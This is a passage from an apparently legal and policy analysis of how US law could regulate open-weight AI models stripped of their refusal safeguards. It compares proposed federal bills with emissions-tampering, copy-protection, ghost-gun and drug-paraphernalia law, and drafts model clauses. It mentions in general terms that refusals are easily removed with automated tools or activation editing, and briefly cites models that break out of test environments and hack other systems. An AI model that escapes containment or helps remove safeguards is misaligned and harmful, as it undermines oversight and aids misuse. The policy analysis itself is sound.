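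The 10²⁶ threshold could also become less useful over time. The bill allows officials to raise it and requires them to consider improvements in training efficiency, but doesn't allow them to lower it. If developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the law won't cover that model unless Congress acts.

### The Great American AI Act and state bans on stripping

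The FRONTIER Act grew out of the broader *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which the same two representatives published as a discussion draft in June. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would have put similar duties on companies with more than $50 million in revenue, required audits of large developers every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million per day of violation.

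The draft's most important feature for stripped models may be its limit on state law. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. As Bullock quotes it, the definition of development includes fine-tuning "or otherwise substantially modifying the weights" before deployment. Removing a model's refusals often fits that definition. A state law against stripping models could therefore have been void, at least where the person doing the stripping counted as a developer.

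A law against distributing stripped models would have had a better chance of surviving preemption. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft left states free to regulate what happens after deployment, including the distribution, offering and use of AI systems. So a state might have been able to punish the person who posted a compressed copy of a stripped model, but not the person who stripped it. A defendant could still have argued that the law in effect regulated development. Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have had no firm precedent for interpreting it.

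Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework proposed up to then, but thinks its preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance. Bullock also found that the draft would have penalized a company for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but didn't make clear what would happen if the auditor found the company's precautions inadequate. A developer might have published a model's weights despite a damning audit of its plan to do so.

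The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption. According to BillTrack50, it would have overridden state laws that imposed new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A state ban on removing refusals would probably have survived, because it imposes none of those duties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists that version as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but Trahan has since written a revised one.

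### Three proposals in December

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

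The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July version with Trahan, hasn't formally joined the revised bill.

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If a model runs on the company's servers, officials could presumably withdraw approval later and have the company switch it off. Approval to publish a model's weights is final in practice. A licensing authority that accounted for this would have to judge an open release by the most dangerous version someone could make from it, which would mean testing the model's resistance to tampering or its abilities once the safeguards are stripped.

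The draft SAFE AI Act goes further, with government evaluators working inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, Hashim and colleagues report. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also hold developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties".

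How far that liability would extend to stripped models depends on two words, "unintended" and "their". When a criminal asks a stripped model for ransomware and gets it, the model has done what its user intended. "Unintended" better describes an AI agent that breaks into a computer without being told to. The bill's sponsors seem to have such cases in mind. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". If the liability is limited to unintended actions, it would not cover most deliberate misuse of stripped models.

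An agent running on a stripped model could also do something its user never wanted, and liability could then depend on whose model the law considers it to be. Suppose a company publishes a model, a hobbyist removes its refusals, and a business uses the stripped copy as an agent that damages a customer's systems. If the copy still counts as the original company's model, that company is liable for an action it could neither observe nor stop. It also couldn't limit the number of such copies or buy insurance based on a sensible estimate of the risk. A cautious American company would probably stop publishing weights.

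If the copy counts as the hobbyist's, developers can keep releasing models openly, but the customer may have nobody worth suing except the business that ran the agent. A compromise would hold the original developer liable only if it released the model without reasonable precautions against foreseeable changes. That would bring back something close to SB 1047's duty of care, and with it the argument over how much precaution is reasonable when anyone can remove a safeguard in an afternoon.

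Jacobs answers critics of regulation in general by saying that "no industry gets to police itself". The sponsors promise due process and say their emergency power is targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Their November statement doesn't mention open weights. Representative Don Beyer said then that they were still seeking comments from experts, and Targeted News Service reports that the text they published on December 2 is only a discussion draft. The sponsors therefore still have time to specify who is responsible for a fine-tuned copy, and developers who publish weights have good reason to ask them to do so.

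### The July dispute over open weights

In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering limits on open models, partly out of concern about Chinese models. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) describes how Nvidia organized an open letter opposing such limits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were missing from the first list of signatories, and coverage soon focused on their absence. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic did not.

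The letter argued that open weights increase competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and that customers depend less on one supplier when they can adapt a model and control their own data. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) reports that Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations also signed. The signatories asked for targeted measures against genuine risks instead of sweeping restrictions.

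Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, said that it also opposed a ban. Masnick was unconvinced and accused the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". The criticism is partly fair, because a strict tamper-resistance rule could end most open releases without an explicit ban. But it doesn't apply to every possible restriction. For instance, a rule requiring developers to filter out knowledge of biological weapons would not affect most fine-tuning.

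Both companies had a commercial interest in this dispute, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones. Those interests don't determine whether stripped models are dangerous enough to justify a restriction.

Slater offers lawmakers a more useful principle: duties should follow a person's actual knowledge and control. The original developer of an open model has both until release. Afterward, it may know that stripped copies exist, but it does not control them. Applied strictly, the principle would justify requiring tests before release, but not holding the developer liable for every later alteration. It would also justify placing duties on the people who currently have the fewest, since the hobbyist who strips a model knows what they removed and the seller of a stripped model controls who uses it.

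Slater's own example shows that an exemption for open developers can easily go too far if a legislature copies it into another law without thinking. In 2025, California passed a law that made operating-system providers collect users' ages. Volunteer projects such as versions of Linux had no user accounts for collecting them, so legislators exempted anyone distributing software under a license that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. That makes sense for age checks, but in a law on dangerous AI models, the same wording would exempt the developers whose safeguards are easiest to remove. Slater doesn't ask for that, and says that openness shouldn't exempt a project from regulation.

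Yet the federal government's voluntary framework for checking new models does something similar by exempting open-source ones. A company can therefore expect a request for a safety check if it offers its model only as a service, but not if it gives the model away permanently. The administration hasn't published details of what a check would involve, according to Gizmodo. Few companies would publish their weights just to avoid a voluntary check, but the exemption would become a serious loophole if Congress made the checks compulsory.

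### Foreign models, old copies and people acting alone

Some of the strongest models that people strip of safeguards come from Chinese developers. The July FRONTIER Act applies to entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which probably includes a Chinese company that offers weights to American users. But a fine would be hard to collect if the company has few American assets. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign developers, according to Masnick, but the complaint was that they had trained their models on the output of American ones. Sanctions might hurt a company's business, but they wouldn't remove existing copies of its model.

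Zhipu, which trained GLM-5.3 in China, might owe duties that American officials couldn't easily enforce. American courts could easily enforce duties against Abliteration, which sells a stripped version from Palo Alto, but it would owe none of the main ones. American companies that published weights would bear the full burden of the rules. Masnick warns that restrictions would leave the world's open software built on foreign models. That is a reason to add duties for American sellers and hosts, whichever country the model came from.

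Models already released are even harder to affect. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have had at least a year after enactment to publish its framework. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to take effect, which they call a very long wait given the pace of AI. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but an order to a developer wouldn't affect copies already downloaded.

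The government's action against a closed model in June 2026 shows the difference. According to Bullock, the Trump administration used export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Claude Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. This was possible because the model ran on servers the company controlled.

A person who removes a model's safeguards at home and posts the result under a username would probably have no obligations under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the July FRONTIER Act. Even if the original developer tested the model carefully and published an honest report, it may have no duty to find this person and no power to make them stop. To hold that person responsible, a legislature would have to prohibit removing the safeguards or distributing the modified model.

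## How older laws define a removed safeguard

American law already prohibits removing the safeguards from some other products. A mechanic who disables a truck's emission controls breaks federal law, and so does a programmer who distributes software for getting around a film's copy protection. Federal gun law also covers some objects that aren't working guns yet, because a buyer can easily finish them. Each statute had to define a safeguard or barrier that someone has defeated or could easily defeat, and courts have spent decades interpreting these definitions.

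### Emission controls and the certified original

Under the Clean Air Act (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*), nobody may "remove or render inoperative" a device or element of design that a vehicle has in order to comply with emission rules. This ban applies whether or not the person acts knowingly until the vehicle reaches its first owner, and after that only to people who disable the controls knowingly. The Act also bans making, selling or installing a part if "a principal effect" is to defeat an emission control and the person "knows or should know" that the part is for that use.

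A part can have more than one principal effect, so a seller gains little by proving that it also saves fuel. The seller also can't avoid the ban by deliberately not asking what customers do with the part. Similar wording for AI would cover an automated tool for removing refusals, and probably a training set of harmful requests with helpful answers. It wouldn't cover ordinary fine-tuning software, which trains a model on whatever the user chooses.

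The definition works because every vehicle has a certified design, and an inspector only has to compare the vehicle with it. A manufacturer can't sell a new vehicle in the United States without a certificate of conformity, and a fact sheet from the EPA, the federal environmental agency, describes the law as a ban on tampering with "EPA-certified vehicles". The same wording can cover other machines with regulated designs. EPA (2020) noted in an enforcement alert that its regulations extend both bans to nonroad vehicles and engines.

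Language models have no such certificate. No American law requires a model to refuse anything, so a person who removes its refusals isn't undoing something the law required.

The simplest substitute would be the file of weights that the developer released, but ordinary fine-tuning changes that file too. An inspector can point to a missing catalytic converter, whereas refusal isn't a separate part of the file. A better substitute would be a record of which subjects the model refused at release, and how often, on a test whose questions an agency kept secret. Officials could then run the same test on a suspect copy. Chinese officials already collect refusal results, but for AI services rather than files of weights.

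A certificate would also need a minimum standard. Without one, a company could certify a chat model that answers most harmful requests, as one of Mistral's official releases does, leaving few safeguards that it would be illegal to remove. Emission rules avoid this by setting limits for every new vehicle. The AI equivalent would be a licensing system for open releases, perhaps using the approvals that the MONITOR Act would require. A ban on stripping modeled on the Clean Air Act would therefore need many of the rules and institutions required to regulate original developers. It would also be hard to enforce against foreign models, because customs officers can turn away an uncertified car at the port but nobody inspects a download from a Chinese server.

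Congress took 20 years to extend its ban on disabling vehicle emission controls to ordinary owners. In 1970 it forbade manufacturers and dealers to disable the controls after a vehicle was sold. It added repair businesses, vehicle traders and fleet operators in 1977. In 1990 it added everyone else and banned parts that defeat the controls. A legislature could regulate safety-stripped models in the same order, starting with companies like Abliteration that sell them and leaving hobbyists for later.

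The Act's exceptions would be worth copying too. Someone may remove an emission control to repair or replace it if the control works properly afterward. Under a similar rule for AI, a seller who removed a model's refusals and put an equally effective filter in front of it could claim to have replaced the safeguard. The EPA may also exempt new vehicles for research, training or national security, and a police unit could use a similar exemption to remove a model's safeguards for a training exercise.

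### Three tests for a copy-protection tool

Film studios encrypt DVDs so that only licensed players can show them. In 1998, worried about how easily pirates could copy digital works, Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It bans getting around such protection and, separately, supplying the means to do it. Judge Newman (2001), in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley*, quoted the statute's three tests for an illegal tool:

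1. Someone designed or produced it primarily to get around the protection.
2. It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that.
3. The supplier markets it for that use, or knowingly works with someone who does.

Meeting any one of these is enough to violate the law. A supplier can do so through the tool's design, even without incriminating advertisements, or through its advertisements, even if the tool is general-purpose.

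The case began in 1999, when Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked out with two other people how to decrypt DVDs and published a program called DeCSS. Eric Corley, who ran a magazine for hackers, posted the program with an article about it. Eight film studios sued. The trial court ordered Corley to stop posting DeCSS and to stop knowingly linking to sites that had it, and the appeals court upheld the order.

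Two of the arguments that failed at trial would matter for stripped models. The defendants said the encryption didn't "effectively" control access because Johansen had broken it so easily, and the judge called this claim spurious. On that reasoning, refusal training could count as a safeguard even though it is easy to remove. The defendants also said the purpose of DeCSS was to let people play DVDs on computers running Linux, and the judge found that irrelevant. Under a similar AI law, the developer of a removal tool might fail with the defense that it was for studying how models work.

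The law would therefore need exceptions, and the DMCA's show a problem to avoid. The DMCA exempts some encryption research, among other things, and the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions every three years. But according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, the temporary exemptions cover only people who get around the protection, not anyone who supplies them with a tool. Under a similar law, a security team could be allowed to strip a model's safeguards but have no lawful supplier of the software to do it.

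A ban on tools would apply to people who write removal software, who fall outside definitions based on a model's answers or history. This could matter because people published stripped models much faster once an automated tool came out.

The stripped model itself is a different matter. DeCSS was the tool, and the decrypted film was still just a film, which copyright law already protected against copying. A stripped model corresponds to the film. Someone who posts one or sells access to it hasn't necessarily supplied a tool for stripping anything, and there is no equivalent of copyright law to cover what they did. (The DMCA probably doesn't cover stripping either. Refusals limit what a model answers, not who can open a copyrighted work, and the Act applies only to people who lack the copyright owner's authority. Many open-weight licenses allow modification.)

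The statute would also have to list which refusals it protects, or it would cover Perplexity's removal of Chinese censorship from R1 1776.

### When computer code is speech

Corley mainly argued that a ban on publishing code violates the First Amendment. The appeals court agreed that code can be speech, since programmers read it and learn from it. But code also makes computers do things, and the court held that the DMCA targeted only this function. Newman compared the DMCA's ban to a ban on skeleton keys that can open jail cells, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

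A law that restricts speech because of its content needs a compelling reason and must use the least restrictive means. A content-neutral law need only serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The DMCA passed this easier test.

The argument for treating model weights as speech is weaker than it was for DeCSS, because people can learn little by reading billions of numbers, though researchers who study a model's internal signals might disagree. But a law against stripped models is harder to describe as content-neutral. The government wanted to stop DeCSS from decrypting films regardless of what they were about, whereas it would want to stop a stripped model from answering certain questions because of what the answers contain. A court could reasonably apply the stricter test to a ban on models that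 explain how to make nerve agents.

The court also distinguished code from recipes and blueprints, which have no effect until a person reads them and acts. A stripped model that breaks into a network by itself resembles DeCSS, while one that explains how to build a bomb produces something closer to a recipe. A law limited to what models do on computers would therefore be more likely to survive a challenge in an American court than one that covers everything they might explain, but it would not cover most help with biological and chemical weapons.

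The court's reasoning about copying could help regulators more. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, reasoned that everyone who received DeCSS could pass on a perfect copy, so publication created a risk of harm immediate enough to justify restricting it. Anyone who receives a model's weights can also pass on a perfect copy. But the ease of copying also limits what a court order can achieve. Hundreds of websites had begun posting DeCSS by the end of 1999. Kaplan acknowledged that it was still widely available when he ordered Corley to take it down, but he hoped the decision would deter other people.

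Kaplan applied a stricter test to links. The studios had to show by clear and convincing evidence that whoever was responsible for a link knew the linked site had the program, knew that offering it was illegal, and kept the link in order to spread the program. The appeals court upheld the result without deciding whether the Constitution required such a demanding test. A similar test would protect a news article that linked to a stripped model to report on it, but probably not a directory meant to help people find such models.

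*Corley* binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and it concerned a small decryption program. A court ruling on model weights would be largely free to decide differently.

### Guns that a buyer can "readily" finish

The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that fires a projectile with an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. Dealers need a license and must check buyers' backgrounds and keep sales records. Manufacturers must mark each gun with a serial number. Some companies claimed these rules didn't apply to them because they sold kits of parts that customers finished at home. Police submitted about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

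In 2022 the federal firearms agency, ATF, adopted a rule that treated some kits and unfinished parts as firearms. ATF uses eight factors to judge whether someone can "readily" complete an item: time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense, availability of parts, scope and feasibility. The proposed version, as quoted by Small Arms Review, required the process to be "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", and no single factor was decisive.

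The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi, Attorney General, et al. v. VanDerStok et al* (2025). The majority considered a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which a person who had never seen it before made into a pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos. To decide whether the kit could be readily converted into a weapon, the majority compared it with the statute's one named example of a covered weapon, the starter gun used at sporting events. A person without special knowledge can make a starter gun fire bullets in less than an hour with an ordinary power tool. The kit took no more work than that, so the law covered it.

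The justices didn't decide which harder-to-assemble kits the law covers. Justice Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until, at some point, it is no longer a heap. The challengers had argued that the law covered no kits at all, so one kit that it clearly covered was enough to defeat their argument.

By the starter-gun standard, people can "readily" strip the safety training from almost any open-weight chat model that fits on their computer. The *Financial Times* journalist removed it from Llama 3.3 in less than half the time it took to build the pistol. The word "readily" would therefore do little to distinguish one open release from another.

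The tamper-resistance condition uses a fixed budget instead, which gives developers a definite target but becomes outdated as attacks get more efficient. A court applying "readily" can consider whatever tools exist at the time, so that standard can adapt. But a model's legal status could then change after release if someone published a new tool. The developer couldn't recall the weights, whereas a gun dealer can stop selling a kit that has become too easy to finish.

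Naming an example, as Congress did with the starter gun, would help with either approach. A statute could name one existing model and cover any other whose safeguards are as easy to remove. Courts and developers could then compare other models with the named one, although they would still need a test of how easily safeguards can be removed.

Gun law's duties, such as serial numbers and background checks, suit AI models less well than its definition does. A kit makes one gun, and a dealer can check the buyer. But anyone who downloads a model can share identical copies worldwide. A serial number would therefore identify the model but not who had it, and background checks would do little to control access after the first leak.

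It is also uncertain whether the "readily" standard is constitutional. The Supreme Court had considered only whether the Gun Control Act allowed ATF's rule. In August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held the rule's key definitions unconstitutional. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), O'Connor found that the eight factors don't establish when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm, which leaves people guessing and gives ATF too much discretion. He also relied on the Second Amendment, which has no obvious application to AI models, but his objection to vagueness could easily apply to them.

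The order protects only the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, and it covers four of the company's products, according to The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional*. ATF may also change the rule itself, since AmmoLand's *ATF Set to Introduce New Frames and Receivers Rule* (2026) had reported in April that a new version was coming.

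Courts have disagreed about the word "readily". ATF defended its rule by pointing out that courts had repeatedly upheld the word in the legal definition of a machine gun. But Stephen Halbrook, a gun-rights lawyer quoted in *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'* (Knighton, 2026), won a 1998 case in which an appeals court found "may be readily assembled" too vague for a city's law on assault weapons. Halbrook concedes that vagueness is somewhat less of a problem if prosecutors must prove that the accused knew which features brought the weapon under the law. An AI statute with the same requirement would protect the company behind model 3, which didn't know that its chatbot had lost its refusals.

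### How clear a law has to be

The leading case on vague product definitions came from the Illinois village of Hoffman Estates, which required shops to get a license before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside sued, and an appeals court agreed that the wording was too vague. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without a dissent in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982).

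A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person can't reasonably know what it prohibits, or if it is so loose that police officers and juries can set their own standards. The justices explained that courts apply this rule more strictly to some laws than to others. Courts accept looser wording when the penalties are civil and in economic regulation, partly because businesses can read the rules in advance and ask officials about them. Requiring that the accused acted knowingly can also make a law less vague. Courts demand much more precision from a law that might inhibit free speech. Whether weights count as speech therefore affects how precisely a law must describe stripped models, as well as whether the government may restrict them at all.

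The court read "designed for use" to mean a product's objective features, which the manufacturer gives it, regardless of what the shopkeeper intends. A roach clip, which holds the end of a marijuana cigarette, qualified, but an ordinary pipe didn't. The village's police chief testified to never having seen anyone use a roach clip for anything else. "Marketed for use" referred to how the shop deliberately displayed its goods, and Flipside had put a drug magazine and books about growing marijuana close to its pipes. The Supreme Court later read "designed for use" the same way in the federal law on drug equipment, in *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States*.

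Stripped models have no feature that indicates their use as clearly as the shape of a roach clip does. Their objective features are their answers and, if someone used activation editing, a repetitive change in the weights. These features can show that a model refuses less than it used to, but neither they nor the 10a Labs figures on applications show that people mainly use it for crime.

"Marketed for use" is easier to apply to AI. It would cover a seller who advertises a model for breaking into other people's computers. It also carries little risk under the First Amendment, because the justices held that a government may ban speech that proposes an illegal transaction. But sellers can avoid it by changing their wording, as they can with Hugging Face's rule about purposes.

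*Hoffman Estates* also bars people whose conduct a law clearly covers from challenging it as unclear about other people's conduct, at least if the law doesn't restrict speech. The person who edited model 2 to refuse nothing couldn't defeat a ban on stripping by arguing that nobody knows whether the ban applies to model 3. The company behind model 3 could make that argument if the government took it to court.

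Village officials were confused about whether the ordinance covered certain items, and the justices conceded that there was a real risk of discriminatory enforcement. They let the ordinance stand because the village hadn't yet enforced it and could still issue clearer guidelines. An AI agency could similarly clarify its rule by publishing worked examples of models that the rule did and didn't cover.

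### Four clauses to try out

Each clause below illustrates one of these patterns, and none comes from a real bill. The "listed harms" would be a schedule of subjects such as nerve agents and ransomware.

1. Emissions pattern: "No person may knowingly remove or disable a safeguard recorded in a model's certificate, or supply anything with that principal effect if they know or should know that it is for that use."
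2. Copy-protection pattern: "No person may supply a tool or service that is primarily designed to remove a model's safeguards against listed harms, that has little other commercial use, or that they market for that purpose."
3. Firearms pattern: "No person may supply, without a license, a model that gives substantial help with listed harms or that someone can readily convert to do so."
4. Drug-equipment pattern: "No person may supply a model designed or marketed for use in causing listed harms."

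| Pattern | Base model (1) | Chatbot that lost refusals by accident (3) | Stripped model sold behind filters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | No, if its certificate lists no safeguards | No, because the company didn't do it knowingly | Covers whoever stripped it, but probably not a seller who only bought it |
| Copy protection | No | No | Probably not, unless the seller also offers stripping as a service |
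| Firearms | Yes, if it is capable enough | Yes, if it is capable enough | Depends on whether the law considers the weights or the filtered service |
| Drug equipment | No | No | Only if its features or advertisements point to a listed harm |

The firearms clause covers the most models because it doesn't require that anyone has removed a safeguard. It would apply to any capable model whose safeguards are easy to remove, including the official release that model 3 started from. In practice it would be a licensing system for open weights, and after O'Connor's ruling it would also be an obvious target for a vagueness challenge.

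The emissions clause is probably the clearest of the four because anyone could look up which safeguards a certificate listed, but it would have no effect until certificates existed. It exempts model 3 because it copies only the Clean Air Act's rule for vehicles that have already reached an owner, which requires that the person knowingly removed the device. The stricter rule for new vehicles doesn't require knowledge. If a legislature applied that rule to companies that supply modified models to customers, the maker of model 3 would be liable for refusals it had lost by accident. That is harsh, but the company could protect itself by running the certificate's test before selling the chatbot.

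Three of the clauses don't clearly cover the seller of model 6. Similarly, the Clean Air Act's list of prohibited acts doesn't mention selling a used car that someone else has tampered with. That gap may be tolerable for cars, since someone has to tamper with each one separately. But one person can remove a model's safeguards for everyone, so a law on models would have to cover suppliers too, as the British offense of making or adapting an image generator does.

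A legislature could add a sentence to the emissions clause: "No person may knowingly supply a model from which someone has removed a certified safeguard, unless they have replaced it with an equally effective one." The seller of model 6 could comply by proving that the filters worked as well as the original refusals. Someone who posted a compressed copy of model 2 for download couldn't, because anyone running it at home could leave the filter out.
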